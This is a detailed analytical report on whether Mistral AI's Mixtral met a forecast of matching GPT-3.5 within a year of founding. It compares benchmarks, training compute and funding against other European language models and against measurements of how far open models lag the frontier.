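The Bard part of the promise is harder to judge because Google soon replaced the March model. The nearest substitute is PaLM 2, the newer model that Google gave Bard in May. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), published by LMSYS, which ran the Arena, reports that PaLM 2 lost 21.6% of its contests with chatbots outside the leading group, while GPT-3.5 lost 12.8%. A model as good as GPT-3.5 was therefore probably better than the March Bard too, though this evidence can't show by how much.

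Mixtral outperformed Llama 2 70B in French, German, Spanish and Italian, which the table doesn't show. It scored between 70.9% and 72.5% on versions of MMLU in these languages, about six to seven points above Llama 2 70B. Mistral AI had greatly increased the share of multilingual text in its training data. Mixtral's scores on the translated tests are slightly higher than its English score, which is odd and makes comparisons across languages doubtful, but its lead over Llama 2 in each language is solid.

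### Where the figures came from

The GPT-3.5 column combines scores from several models. OpenAI reported the MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, WinoGrande and GSM8K scores in its March 2023 GPT-4 report, without naming the version of GPT-3.5. The MT-Bench score is for the November 2023 snapshot, and the Arena rating is for the June one. The Mixtral results are for the base model in the first six rows and the assistant in the last two.

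Jiang and colleagues tested their own models on a hand-checked subset of MBPP but give no source for GPT-3.5's MBPP score. If that score is for the full set, Mixtral's one clear win compares scores on different sets of questions.

The comparison leaves out HumanEval, the other programming test. The same paper gives Mixtral's HumanEval score, 40.2%, in a separate table with the Llama models. OpenAI had published a score of 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and Google used it in its Gemini report, so Mistral AI could easily have included it. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the omission. The obvious explanation is that Mixtral would have lost by almost eight points, contradicting their claim that it matches or beats GPT-3.5 on every benchmark tested. Averaged over HumanEval and MBPP, the two models score almost the same, about 50% each.

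Mistral AI's own measurements also varied by more than the gaps in the table. The company reported an MMLU score of 60.1% for Mistral 7B in that model's paper and 62.5% in the Mixtral paper. The 2.4-point difference is four times Mixtral's lead over GPT-3.5.

Mixtral had a real but modest lead over the ChatGPT that existed when Mistral AI made its promise, which is the fairest comparison. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, from June 2023, gives GPT-3.5 Turbo 7.94 on MT-Bench and GPT-4 8.99. Mixtral's 8.30 is about a third of the way from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Its Arena rating was also 16 points above that of ChatGPT's March snapshot, which corresponds to 52.3% of the votes between the two.

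### What outsiders found

The best independent test came within two weeks of the launch. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the same prompts to the assistant version of Mixtral and the then-current GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answering directly | 67.8% | 68.8% |
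| MMLU, reasoning first | 70.1% | 59.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 71.0% | 60.8% |
| GSM8K | 78.0% | 71.7% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% | 45.1% |
| ODEX (programming) | 52.6% | 40.6% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 8.9% | 1.4% |

Mixtral won only the first of these, which was its only win in the 12 comparisons that Akter and colleagues made. It was close on knowledge and school mathematics, and often ahead on the parts of BIG-Bench Hard that test language understanding, such as spotting sarcasm. But it was far behind on programming and on tasks with many steps.

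Some of the gap may come from the format of the answers. In the reasoning-first version of MMLU, the testers recorded "C" whenever they could not find an answer in the reply, so models also lost points for straying from the format. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had the same problem with chatty models in *HELM Lite*, a Stanford comparison that included Mixtral. They also found that some models scored lower than the developers had reported, and could not tell why because developers often keep their prompts private. Format is unlikely to explain 29 points on HumanEval, though, where Mistral AI's own score for Mixtral was even lower.

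GPT-3.5's HumanEval score had risen from 48.1% in OpenAI's March report to 74.4%. The two tests used different prompts, but OpenAI had probably also improved the model. In programming, Mixtral therefore came fairly close to the GPT-3.5 of early 2023 but was far behind the version sold in December.

Public votes, however, put two other open models, Tulu 2 and the Chinese Yi-34B-Chat, within ten points of GPT-3.5's June snapshot, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), published four days before Mixtral's announcement. The organisers also noted a "strange performance drop" in GPT-3.5's November snapshot. Mistral AI was therefore one of several developers reaching the same level, though it stood out for how quickly it did so from nothing. The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open-source LLM, surpassing GPT-3.5* (2023), in a January 2024 update, concluded that many organisations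 seemed to find this level relatively easy to reach, while nobody had matched GPT-4.

### Whether Mistral Medium showed the large margin

On the day it announced Mixtral, Mistral also offered a stronger model, Mistral Medium, through its paid service. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) describes the model as a prototype and gives it 8.6 on MT-Bench. That score is 0.2 to 0.3 points above those of the June and November snapshots of GPT-3.5, and nearly two thirds of the way from the March snapshot's score to GPT-4's. Maginative's *Mistral AI Launches Platform Services with API Access* reported that the model beat GPT-3.5 on all metrics.

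Few people could check this at the time. In *Mistral-Medium versus GPT-3.5 Turbo?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users who signed up that December said they were put on a waiting list. They calculated that the model cost about four times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Mixtral was cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo when Akter and colleagues rented it from the cloud company Together.

Better evidence came in late January 2024, when Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* reproduced the Arena's top ten. Mistral Medium was fifth and Mixtral eighth, and no version of GPT-3.5 made the list. Mistral Medium ranked between the June snapshot of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. If their ratings had barely changed since December, Mistral Medium was 32 to 41 points ahead of the best version of GPT-3.5 and would have won 55% or 56% of the votes between them. GPT-4 Turbo would have won about 67% against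 the same version of GPT-3.5.

The lead didn't last. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), the successor to Chatbot Arena, ranked the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 346th out of 427 models, Mistral Medium 350th, the November 2023 snapshot 356th and Mixtral 360th. The January snapshot came out after the deadline, so it doesn't count against the forecast. But the November snapshot was already on sale when Mistral Medium appeared, and a model with a large margin over it should rank more than six places higher.

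Mistral Medium was therefore probably better than GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023, and perhaps clearly better. Mistral still did not keep its promise of a large margin, because the gap in votes was modest and hardly anyone outside the company could use the model before the deadline.

### Testing the efficiency claim

Mistral AI claimed a 10- to 100-fold gain over public methods. Llama 2 70B, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, is a good stand-in for those methods because Meta published a detailed account of it in July 2023. To match it with a tenth of the compute, Mistral AI would have had to train Mixtral on only 1.1 trillion tokens. With a hundredth of the compute, it would have had to use 110 billion tokens, which is far too few to be believable.

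Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens Mixtral was trained on. The gain in training efficiency is 5.4-fold if it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, as Llama 2 was, and 2.7-fold if it was trained on 4 trillion. These figures somewhat understate the gain at equal quality, because Mixtral was also better than Llama 2 at mathematics and programming.

Mistral 7B provides a second check because its GPU-hours are public. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 GPU-hours come to 9 × 10²² FLOP on A100s or 2.9 × 10²³ on H100s. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the model did as well on reasoning as a Llama 2 model more than three times its size. A 22-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Mistral 7B therefore took about a third of that compute if Mistral AI used A100s, and no less if it used H100s. On knowledge questions, the equivalent Llama 2 model was only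 1.9 times as large, so the efficiency gain was smaller.

A tenfold gain looks more plausible when Mixtral is compared with GPT-3.5, because Mixtral would achieve that gain if it was trained on no more than 3.3 trillion tokens. But OpenAI's methods were secret, so Mistral AI did not make this comparison. The estimate for GPT-3.5 could also be wrong by a factor of 31.

The mixture-of-experts design could account for the whole gain over Llama 2. With the same number of tokens, using 12.9 billion parameters per token instead of 70 billion cuts the arithmetic 5.4-fold. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design resembles GShard, which Google had already published. Training such a model well still took skill, and theirs was the first mixture-of-experts model to lead the open models. So the founders' experience was very valuable, mostly because it let them apply known methods quickly and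 well.

Licensed text seems to have mattered less than the memo suggested. Mistral AI's launch announcement mentions only data extracted from the open web. Mensch told Smith in September that the team had put a lot of effort into "the data side", so its advantage probably came from how it selected and cleaned publicly available text.

### How European the result was

The team was mostly European, but its experience came from American-owned companies. Mensch and Lample had studied at École Polytechnique and Lacroix at École Normale Supérieure, and all three then learned to train large models at Meta or Google's DeepMind. Mixtral is therefore poor evidence that Europe could have trained such a team without American laboratories, though it is better evidence for the memo's argument that Europe could get experienced people to start a company in Paris. Mistral AI wrote that many, if not most,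 of the field's talented people came from Europe, and that it could persuade a large number of them to join.

American investment didn't change who controlled Mistral. Lightspeed led the seed round, but that didn't make it the company's owner. The second round, in December, raised $385 million at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, according to École Polytechnique, so the new investors bought about a fifth of the company at most. That round was much larger than the 200 million forecast in the memo, and it came at least six months earlier than forecast.

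The computing hardware was the least European part of Mistral's project. In the Mixtral paper, Jiang and colleagues thank CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and Scaleway, a French one, for technical support during training. In the Mistral 7B paper, they thank CoreWeave for round-the-clock help with their cluster. Neither paper gives the location of the chips or explains how the work was divided, but CoreWeave's data centres were in the United States at the time, so a good part of the training probably took place there.

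The Mistral 7B paper also thanks the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for "their resources and help". So a start-up could get time on a European public machine within five months of its founding, sooner than the official calls for AI projects would have allowed. Jiang and colleagues don't describe how the company got access or how much computing time it used.

### Applying the two wordings

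The table checks Mixtral against each condition of the strict wording.

| Condition | Mixtral's result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Release within twelve months of founding | About eight months | Yes |
| European headquarters, no controlling owner elsewhere | Paris, with minority investors from abroad | Yes |
| Own pre-training, on machines in Europe | Own pre-training, at least partly with CoreWeave | Probably not |
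| At least 70.0% on MMLU | 68.8% | No |
| At least 57.1% on GSM8K | 71.7% with more help than the wording allows, 58.4% in the company's own test | Probably |
| At least 48.1% on HumanEval | 45.1% | No |
| Arena rating at least equal to the best GPT-3.5 | 1121 against 1117 | Yes |

The answer is no. Mixtral failed on MMLU only on a technicality, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.8% in the same test and would have failed too. The wording is flawed because it compares thresholds from OpenAI's tests with scores from someone else's. If it had instead required Mixtral to beat GPT-3.5 in the same outside test, Mixtral would have passed on MMLU but missed on HumanEval by 29 points, so the answer would still be no.

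Mistral Medium may have passed the tests, but it isn't enough to count the strict version of the forecast as met. The company kept the model behind a waiting list, and a forecaster would have had no independent HumanEval score with which to resolve the question.

Under the lenient wording, the answer is yes. Mistral AI's research team worked in Paris, and the company pre-trained Mixtral itself and reported a score of 70.6% on MMLU. The final training run can't have begun before the company existed, so Mixtral also met the deadline. The answer depends on accepting Mistral's own test result, because the 68.8% that Akter and colleagues measured would have been too low.

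## What other European developers produced

Mistral AI stood out from the other developers in the table below mainly because it came close to GPT-3.5 sooner after starting from scratch. By the end of 2025, two publicly funded projects, Apertus and EuroLLM, also had models that roughly matched GPT-3.5 on knowledge and school mathematics.

The table covers models that European developers pre-trained themselves. Training compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. A dagger marks an MMLU score that isn't comparable with GPT-3.5's 70.0%, and a dash marks a missing figure.

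| Model | Developer | Start | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Machine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, international, based in France | 2021 | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Jean Zay | 39.1% |
| Luminous-Supreme | Aleph Alpha, Germany | – | August 2022 | 70 billion | – | – | – | GPT-3's level† |
| Poro 34B | Silo AI and the University of Turku, Finland | – | 2024 | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | LUMI | – |
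| Salamandra-7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | – | October 2024 | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ | MareNostrum 5 | – |
| Teuken-7B | OpenGPT-X, Germany | 2022 | November 2024 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | JUWELS | – |
| Minerva-7B | Sapienza University, Italy | – | November 2024 | 7.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | Leonardo | – |
| EuroLLM-9B | Consortium led from Portugal | 2023 | December 2024 | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | MareNostrum 5 | 57.5%†, later 65.5%† |
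| Apertus 8B | Swiss AI Initiative, Switzerland | 2024 | September 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Alps | 57.3%† |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative, Switzerland | 2024 | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Alps | 67.9%† |
| EuroLLM-22B | Consortium led from Portugal | – | December 2025 | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | EuroHPC machines | 69.8%† |
| GPT-NL | TNO and two partners, Netherlands | Late 2023 | Pilots from February 2026 | – | – | – | Snellius | – |
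| Olala mini | OVHcloud, France | – | November 2026 | 7 billion (1 billion active) | – | – | JUPITER, MeluXina, Jean Zay | – |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM, EU consortium | February 2025 | December 2026 | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | Leonardo | – |

The EuroLLM and Apertus scores come from *EuroLLM-22B*. The EuroLLM team had each finished assistant write free-form answers, which three language models judged as right or wrong. OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 with five worked examples before each question, so a gap of a few points from its 70.0% is weak evidence that a model is better or worse. The EuroLLM team was also comparing its own models with their rivals.

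The European Open Source AI Index also lists TildeOpen-30b from Latvia and Lucie-7B from France, among other models. Several of its other European entries build on another developer's base model. Poro's developers pre-trained the first version themselves but built the second on Meta's Llama.

### BLOOM read too little text for its size

BLOOM had as many parameters as GPT-3 and slightly more training compute. It came from BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand volunteer researchers with access to a public supercomputer. But when researchers at Bloomberg tested BLOOM in 2023, it scored 39.1% on MMLU with five examples, about five points below GPT-3 and 31 below GPT-3.5.

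A shortage of compute explains little of this. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% with only one and a half times BLOOM's compute. The BLOOM team trained a very large model on two tokens per parameter, a tenth of the compute-optimal number. The same compute would have been enough to train a model with 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens.

The team couldn't have known this when it chose BLOOM's size, because DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule a few weeks after training began. It was then too late to shrink the model, so the team added 25 billion tokens to the run. These were all repeats, because its collection held only 341 billion tokens. More repetition would have worked well for a smaller model. According to the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a year later, 3.3 passes over the collection are as useful as about 1.08 trillion new tokens, nearly as many as the 57-billion-parameter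 model needed.

BLOOM was also trained on little English. Its training data covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and English made up 30% of it by volume, or very roughly 110 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly English. Chinese made up 16% of BLOOM's data and French 13%. Many of the other languages took up almost none of it, since the workshop found so little text in them. The text in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, came to 170 kilobytes, about the length of a novella.

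The team's choice of text may have lowered the model's score by a few more points. Volunteers picked most of the sources by hand, and filters removed spam and other text that wasn't written by people for people. The team deliberately did not rank the rest. Favouring educational pages, as FineWeb-Edu later did, raises MMLU scores.

Inexperience with large runs doesn't seem to have hurt BLOOM. Its training error jumped only once and recovered quickly, and spare servers replaced broken ones. Post-training can't explain the 39.1% either, because that is the base model's score. Post-training does help explain why BLOOM never became a rival to ChatGPT. The team made an assistant version, BLOOMZ, by turning 83 existing research datasets into instructions, but didn't train it on people's preferences between answers.

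### Apertus had more compute than GPT-3.5 probably did

Training Apertus 70B took 2.4 times as much compute as Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-3.5. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the team had enough compute to extend the run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. In the EuroLLM team's tests, Apertus 70B scored 67.9% on MMLU, 80.0% on GSM8K and 44.5% on HumanEval.

The fairest comparison is with the scores Akter and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo in December 2023, because they also tested assistants rather than base models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.8% or 70.1% on MMLU, depending on the prompt, 78.0% on GSM8K and 74.4% on HumanEval. Apertus 70B therefore roughly matched it on knowledge and school mathematics but was far behind on programming. Apertus came out 21 months after Mixtral and used at least eight times as much compute, unless Mixtral was trained on more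 than 10 trillion tokens.

The table compares Apertus with other models that the EuroLLM team tested in the same way. The third column is an average over the official EU languages.

| Model | MMLU, English | MMLU, EU languages | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 57.3% | 54.0% | 67.7% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 68.3% | 54.3% | 84.9% | 59.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 69.3% | 49.3% | 93.4% | 86.4% |
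| EuroLLM-9B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 74.6% | 50.8% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8% | 65.6% | 85.5% | 53.9% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.9% | 61.7% | 80.0% | 44.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion parameters) | 77.3% | 76.0% | 95.5% | 73.6% |

Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are close to a controlled comparison because they are the same size and were both trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Llama scores 11 points higher on MMLU in English and 20 points higher on HumanEval, but the two are level on MMLU in the EU languages. Training compute can't explain that pattern, so the cause must be the training text, the languages or the post-training.

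One obvious possible explanation is the number of languages Apertus covers. About 40% of its training tokens were text in languages other than English. That still left around 9 trillion tokens of English, code and mathematics, several times what GPT-3.5 was probably trained on in total, so the model didn't lack English text. But a model with 8 billion parameters has limited capacity, and whatever it stores about Romansh or Yoruba takes up capacity that Llama can use for English. This should matter less at 70 billion parameters.

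There is better evidence that Apertus's post-training was weak. EuroLLM-22B beats Apertus 70B on all four measures in the table, with a twelfth of its training compute. The EuroLLM developers acknowledge that their base model trails the Apertus one, so Apertus must have lost its lead in post-training, the stages that turned it into an assistant. Its developers had discarded post-training data without a permissive licence, while the EuroLLM team trained on millions of answers generated by stronger models.

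Hernández-Cano and colleagues also suspect that they pre-trained the 70-billion-parameter model with too low a learning rate. This is their main hypothesis for why the model, unlike Apertus 8B, did not suddenly improve when they lowered the rate at the end. The tight schedule had left no time for proper tests at that size. Xu and colleagues later doubled the rate for the same model with good results, which supports the hypothesis.

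Respecting websites' opt-outs probably did little harm, because it removed little text. The design was not weak either. In trials on models with 3 billion parameters, the team's changes to the standard design and training method cut the number of tokens needed to reach the same training error by 30–40%.

### EuroLLM gained eight points without a new base model

Post-training made an even clearer difference within the EuroLLM family. The team post-trained its first 9-billion-parameter assistant on 1.95 million examples, as Martins and colleagues report. A year later, it post-trained a nearly identical base model on 10.6 million examples, most of them with answers from stronger models.

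| EuroLLM-9B | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 57.5% | 69.3% | 35.4% |
| Second assistant | 65.5% | 74.6% | 50.8% |

The base model had probably already learned most of the answers, but the first assistant was bad at giving them, so the eight-point gain doesn't mean the model learned that many new facts in post-training. This is good news for a lab with a fixed deadline, because post-training needs very little compute.

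After the same treatment, EuroLLM-22B's MMLU score rose from 65.3% to 69.8%, 0.2 points below the threshold in the lenient wording, which accepts a developer's own test. The model scored well above GPT-3.5's original 57.1% on GSM8K and also exceeded its original 48.1% on HumanEval, though GPT-3.5 Turbo's HumanEval score was far higher than that by the end of 2023. Training EuroLLM-22B took about a fifth of GPT-3.5's estimated compute, within the budget a lab starting in 2023 should have planned for.

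So a consortium of universities and small companies can reach roughly this level on public machines, though it took EuroLLM several attempts. Judging by the project's grant numbers, its first award of machine time came from a 2023 call and two more came from calls in 2024. The 9-billion-parameter model came out in December 2024. At 40% utilisation, the team's 400 H100s could have trained it in 16 days, so most of the time between the 2023 call and the release went into work other than this training run.

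### OpenEuroLLM's first year

Jan Hajič at Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, the larger and better-known consortium. The project began in February 2025, according to ilSoftware.it's *L'Europa pubblica Prelude 9B*. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* puts its budget at about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million), most of it from grants.

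After a year, OpenEuroLLM had no model near GPT-3.5's level. In March 2026 it listed what it had produced: new datasets, a shared catalogue of training text, software for running the same job on different supercomputers, and a set of experimental models with 2 billion parameters each. Some of these models were trained on 4 trillion tokens to test how much text in each language a larger model should get. One such run takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, and two take about as much compute as a lab needs today to reach GPT-3.5's level. The consortium therefore used enough compute for research to have trained a model at that level.

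That was a defensible choice for a research project, and other labs can use the results. Hajič also named getting enough compute for the final models as an obstacle. By then the project had secured time on four EuroHPC machines for its remaining period, but it expected to need more.

The first official model, Prelude 9B, followed on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). The consortium trained it on 1,024 of Leonardo's A100s, about 7% of the machine. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken 49 days of the project's first 22 months.

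Prelude is only a base model, so it can't yet be compared with ChatGPT. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, promises an assistant version within weeks. It ranks Prelude among the strongest open models the consortium tested in several languages, and calls it broadly competitive in English with fully open models of its size. EuroLLM-9B reached 65.5% on MMLU with two fifths of Prelude's compute and older training text, so a well-made Prelude assistant has a fair chance of passing 70%.

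The consortium seems to have learned from earlier projects when choosing its text mix. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the text, compared with a little over half for EuroLLM-9B, and 34 other languages share the rest. A new tokenizer partly makes up for those languages' smaller share. It has 262,144 entries and, according to GeekRadar, needs 2.12 tokens per word on Wikipedia articles in 38 languages, 8% fewer than the 2.31 needed by the consortium's smaller version.

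### Two other projects from 2026

GPT-NL is a Dutch model from the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that the project started in late 2023 with €13.5 million and that its first five pilot users began testing in late February 2026. The developers say the model is better at summarising than GPT-3, which dates from 2020. That is a modest claim for a model that took more than two years.

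Money for the final run can't have been the problem, since 10²³ FLOP costs a few hundred thousand dollars at most. TechRadar's *Nederland bouwt aan eigen AI en test GPT-NL nu in de praktijk* reports that GPT-NL had 25 developers, about the team size that the one-year plan assumes. But GPT-NL took on the harder task of negotiating paid licences with Dutch news publishers, while the plan relies on text that a lab can download.

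OVHcloud, a French cloud company, trained Olala mini from scratch on three public supercomputers. Alliancy's *OVHcloud entraîne Olala mini, son premier LLM maison* values the machine time at €7 million. That is over 30 times the price of a 10²³ FLOP run, although OVHcloud also used the time to build a new team. The company hasn't reported a score on a benchmark like MMLU and cites commercial use instead. The search engine Qwant replaced another model with Olala mini and reports 20% faster answers at a third of the running cost.

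OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, argues in ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* that the skills have spread and that training costs a twentieth of what it did three years ago. The cost figure is plausible because, if the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls 2.8-fold a year, it falls 22-fold in three years, even without cheaper chips.

### A start-up and a consortium compared

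| | Mistral AI | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One company | 20 institutions, companies and computing centres |
| Money | €105 million in its first round | About €35 million in total |
| Chips | Mostly rented | Time on public supercomputers |
| First model of 7 billion parameters or more | After 5 months | After 22 months |
| Assistant near GPT-3.5's level | After 8 months | None yet |
| Published | Weights | Weights, code, logs, intermediate versions and most of the training text |

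By Hajič's account, slow access to machines explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the consortium had enough compute in its first year to train a smaller model but chose to run experiments instead. A company that has promised investors a product by December can't put off training a model to run experiments.

The effect of experience is harder to judge. Mistral's founders had built leading models at Meta and DeepMind. OpenEuroLLM also had people who had trained large models, since Silo AI, which made Poro, helps to lead it. Mistral combined more relevant experience with a single goal and quick access to rented chips, so nobody can tell from this comparison which of the three mattered most.

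Being a start-up did not guarantee a GPT-3.5-level model. Aleph Alpha had a model at GPT-3's level in 2022, months before Mistral existed, but never sold one known for matching GPT-3.5. Its later Pharia model has only 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as its earlier Luminous-Supreme. aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* reports that the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha in April 2026.

Public projects have also delivered much less than their supporters asked for. *Launching an 'AI moonshot' to develop a European large language model* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, proposed that the European Commission back an open model in three sizes, the largest in the range of GPT-4. Almost three years later, OpenEuroLLM's first official model has 9 billion parameters.

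A company, Italy's Domyn, leads the Commission's latest attempt. Its project, EUROPA, won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge and must produce a model that covers all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The selection took four months. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that Domyn also has 5,760 Blackwell chips of its own. If the company can spare them, those chips should remove some of the waiting that slowed earlier projects.

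### What the developers were aiming for

The developers can fairly reply that they never aimed to do well on an English benchmark. OpenEuroLLM promises models that are open, comply with EU rules and preserve linguistic diversity. The EuroLLM team set out to cover all 24 official EU languages and wants others to build on its work. In IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), Saskia Lensink of TNO says her team would be satisfied if GPT-NL were about as good as earlier popular models at tasks such as simplifying official letters. She also concedes that a sovereign model is irrelevant if nobody uses it.

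EuroLLM's results best support this answer. The table gives scores for translation between English and the other EU languages, which a program calculated by comparing each translation with a human one.

| Model | FLORES | WMT24++ | WMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 88.9 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 88.9 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 85.1 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 70.2 |
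| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.8 | 84.0 | 83.9 |

EuroLLM-9B beats Llama 3.3 70B on all three tests, although Llama has nearly eight times as many parameters. The two WMT columns are more reliable evidence, because the first EuroLLM-9B assistant was trained on examples from the FLORES collection. Only Google DeepMind's Gemma matches or beats EuroLLM-9B on both WMT tests.

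The advantage doesn't extend far beyond translation. On MMLU in the EU languages, EuroLLM-22B scores 65.6% and Mistral Small 3.2 scores 76.0%, with almost the same number of parameters. EuroLLM's score drops by four points between English and the other languages, which is less than most models' scores do, and the American OLMo 3 7B's drops by 20. But Mistral's drops by only one, so a developer can get good results in Finnish or Czech without accepting weak ones in English. None of these tests includes GPT-3.5, so they don't show whether EuroLLM-22B beats it in those languages.

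The stronger defence of Prelude is its openness. Mistral AI has never disclosed what text it trained Mixtral on, so an outsider who finds a mistake in the model can only guess where it came from. With Prelude, a researcher can put the same question to a series of saved versions, find the first one that gets it wrong, and look up what text the model was being trained on at that point. This isn't yet possible for the last 2 trillion tokens, because the consortium is still preparing that data.

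## From one fixed level to forecasts of parity

Mistral AI reached roughly GPT-3.5's level eight months after it was founded. A forecaster who extrapolates from that pace might predict that a European lab will soon catch up with the leaders. Checking that prediction requires knowing how far behind the followers are and whether the gap is shrinking.

### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current best score. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and Mistral AI announced Mixtral on 11 December 2023, so Mistral's lag that day was 376 days, or just over 12 months. Epoch AI dates the first GPT-3.5 model to 15 March 2022, and the lag counted from that date is 21 months.

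The same lag in months can mean a different gap in points, depending on how fast models improve. According to Epoch AI, a one-year lag equals 14 points at the frontier's recent pace, but only 6 at the pace of models that don't reason at length.

A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

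The treatment of near-ties can matter even more. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weights model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months under this rule, but it would be six months if the open model's central score had to be strictly higher.

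### How long GPT-3 took to spread

In 2022, Ben Cottier studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020. DeepMind was probably the first to surpass it. It built a better model, Gopher, about seven months later, but didn't present it until December 2021. Anyone relying on announcements would have measured a lag of 18 months instead of seven. Cottier estimated that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

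Meta was the first developer to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, publishing OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3. The volunteer collective EleutherAI had made the only other declared attempt, but its 20-billion-parameter model was not equivalent to GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B cost less than GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
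| Compute for the whole project | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration | 92 days | 78 days |

The GPT-3 figures are very uncertain, with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million for the whole project. Cottier attributed most of the saving to better chips, as Meta used A100s and OpenAI had used the older V100s. Free software for spreading a training job over many chips had also made the engineering easier.

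Money and experience could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that with $10 million for compute, four people with two years' combined experience with billion-parameter models could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $2 million, only a leading lab could have done it, because it would have had to use its chips very efficiently and get the final training run right with almost no trial and error.

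By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 models comparable to GPT-3. He was 85% confident that all the publicly known ones came from companies that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million, or from partnerships with such companies. BLOOM came from one of these partnerships. Cottier concluded that access to compute was the biggest obstacle, but that attention to large language models also mattered. Unlike Google, DeepMind was already taking them seriously when GPT-3 appeared, and it caught up sooner.

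Mistral AI matched GPT-3.5 in about half the time Meta had taken to copy GPT-3, and with far less money. By 2023 the Chinchilla and Llama papers had explained much of the method, and ChatGPT had made the goal obvious to everyone in the field.

### How far behind the followers are now

Most measurements cover open-weights models, because outsiders can easily date and test them. *How far behind are open models?* compares them with closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones since 2023.

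| Follower | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weights model, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best American open-weights model, 3 December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Open-weights models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Open-weights models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weights models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
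| Open-weights models, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

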